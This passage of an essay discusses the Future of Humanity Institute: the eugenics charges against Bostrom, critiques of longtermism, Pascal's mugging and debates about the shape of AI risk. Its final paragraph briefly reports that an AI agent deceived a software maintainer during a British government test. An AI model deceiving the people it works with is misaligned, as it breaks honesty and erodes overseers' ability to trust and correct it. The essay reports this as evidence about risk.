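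Defenders have replied in two different ways. *Most people endorse some form of eugenics*, written partly in response to the accusations against Bostrom, accepts a broad definition of the word and argues that it applies to nearly everybody. This somewhat weakens the charge, but under so broad a definition the word no longer distinguishes a couple who take a test for a hereditary disease from a state that sterilises its citizens. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition* rejects the comparison between transhumanism and eugenics as "farcical" but takes other criticisms seriously, including the movement's racial and gender imbalance and the danger that some plans for a safer future would worsen inequality. Torres grants that some longtermists do not hold the views the essay attacks.

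The final report supports the defenders' account of what FHI mainly worked on. Sandberg devotes a few of its more than ninety pages to human enhancement and many more to existential risk and AI. But he leaves out the email, the suspension and the eugenics charge, which is strange in a history with a section headed "Where we failed". The charge has some basis in what Bostrom and a few colleagues wrote about intelligence, but it is badly wrong as a description of the institute, because most of FHI's research had nothing to do with heredity.

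### People, philosophy and machines

Even if Torres is right that Bostrom never really gave up the belief in his email, longtermism still depends on premises that anyone can examine, such as whether people who may never exist have a claim on us and whether anybody can foresee an action's effects over a million years. Neither Ord's generosity nor Bostrom's email determines whether those premises are true. A researcher's prejudices are a good reason to recheck the work itself.

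One of Torres's criticisms does bear on the philosophy. Ord writes that humanity should fulfil its long-term potential, and that this would probably involve becoming something beyond present-day humans. Somebody has to decide what counts as potential, and a person who ranks lives by intelligence may decide badly. Still, a longtermist could want future people to be safe and happy without wanting to redesign them.

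FHI's own philosophers found some of the hardest problems for longtermism. In 2009 Bostrom published a short paper on Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an immense reward in return. You don't believe him, but if you judge the offer by multiplying the reward by its probability, he can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look rational. An argument that sets trillions of future lives against a tiny change in the risk of extinction may have the same flaw. Sandberg acknowledges that the puzzle has obvious implications for research on exotic risks.

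Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, objects to the research on other grounds. She told Ough that much of it was of low quality and might even have harmed people's understanding of global risk. She thinks it is a mistake to treat AI, pandemics and climate as separate categories of danger when the same institutions and incentives produce many of the dangers. FHI usually answered that a small institute could do little about such deep causes in the short run. Cremer could be right about this whether or not longtermism is sound, since people who care only about the next fifty years also need to know where the risks come from.

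The case for worrying about AI doesn't require longtermism either. A 1 per cent chance that AI will kill all eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War, without counting future people. Longtermism could also be correct even if AI turned out to be fairly safe. Longtermists would then have reason to work on something else, such as the engineered pandemics that FHI's biosecurity team studied.

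The danger from AI depends on what the systems are like, and people who took FHI's subject seriously disagreed about that. In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer at the institute, argued that a collection of specialised AI services could do most of what people wanted from superintelligence without any single system pursuing goals of its own. Seth Baum, who works on catastrophic risk at another think tank, told Ough that the paperclip machine now looked outmoded because AI seemed to be developing as many systems, though he said the technology might change direction again. Companies have since built agents that pursue goals over long tasks, and these agents, including the one that deceived a software maintainer in the British government's test, are better evidence about the risk than anything in Bostrom's old emails.
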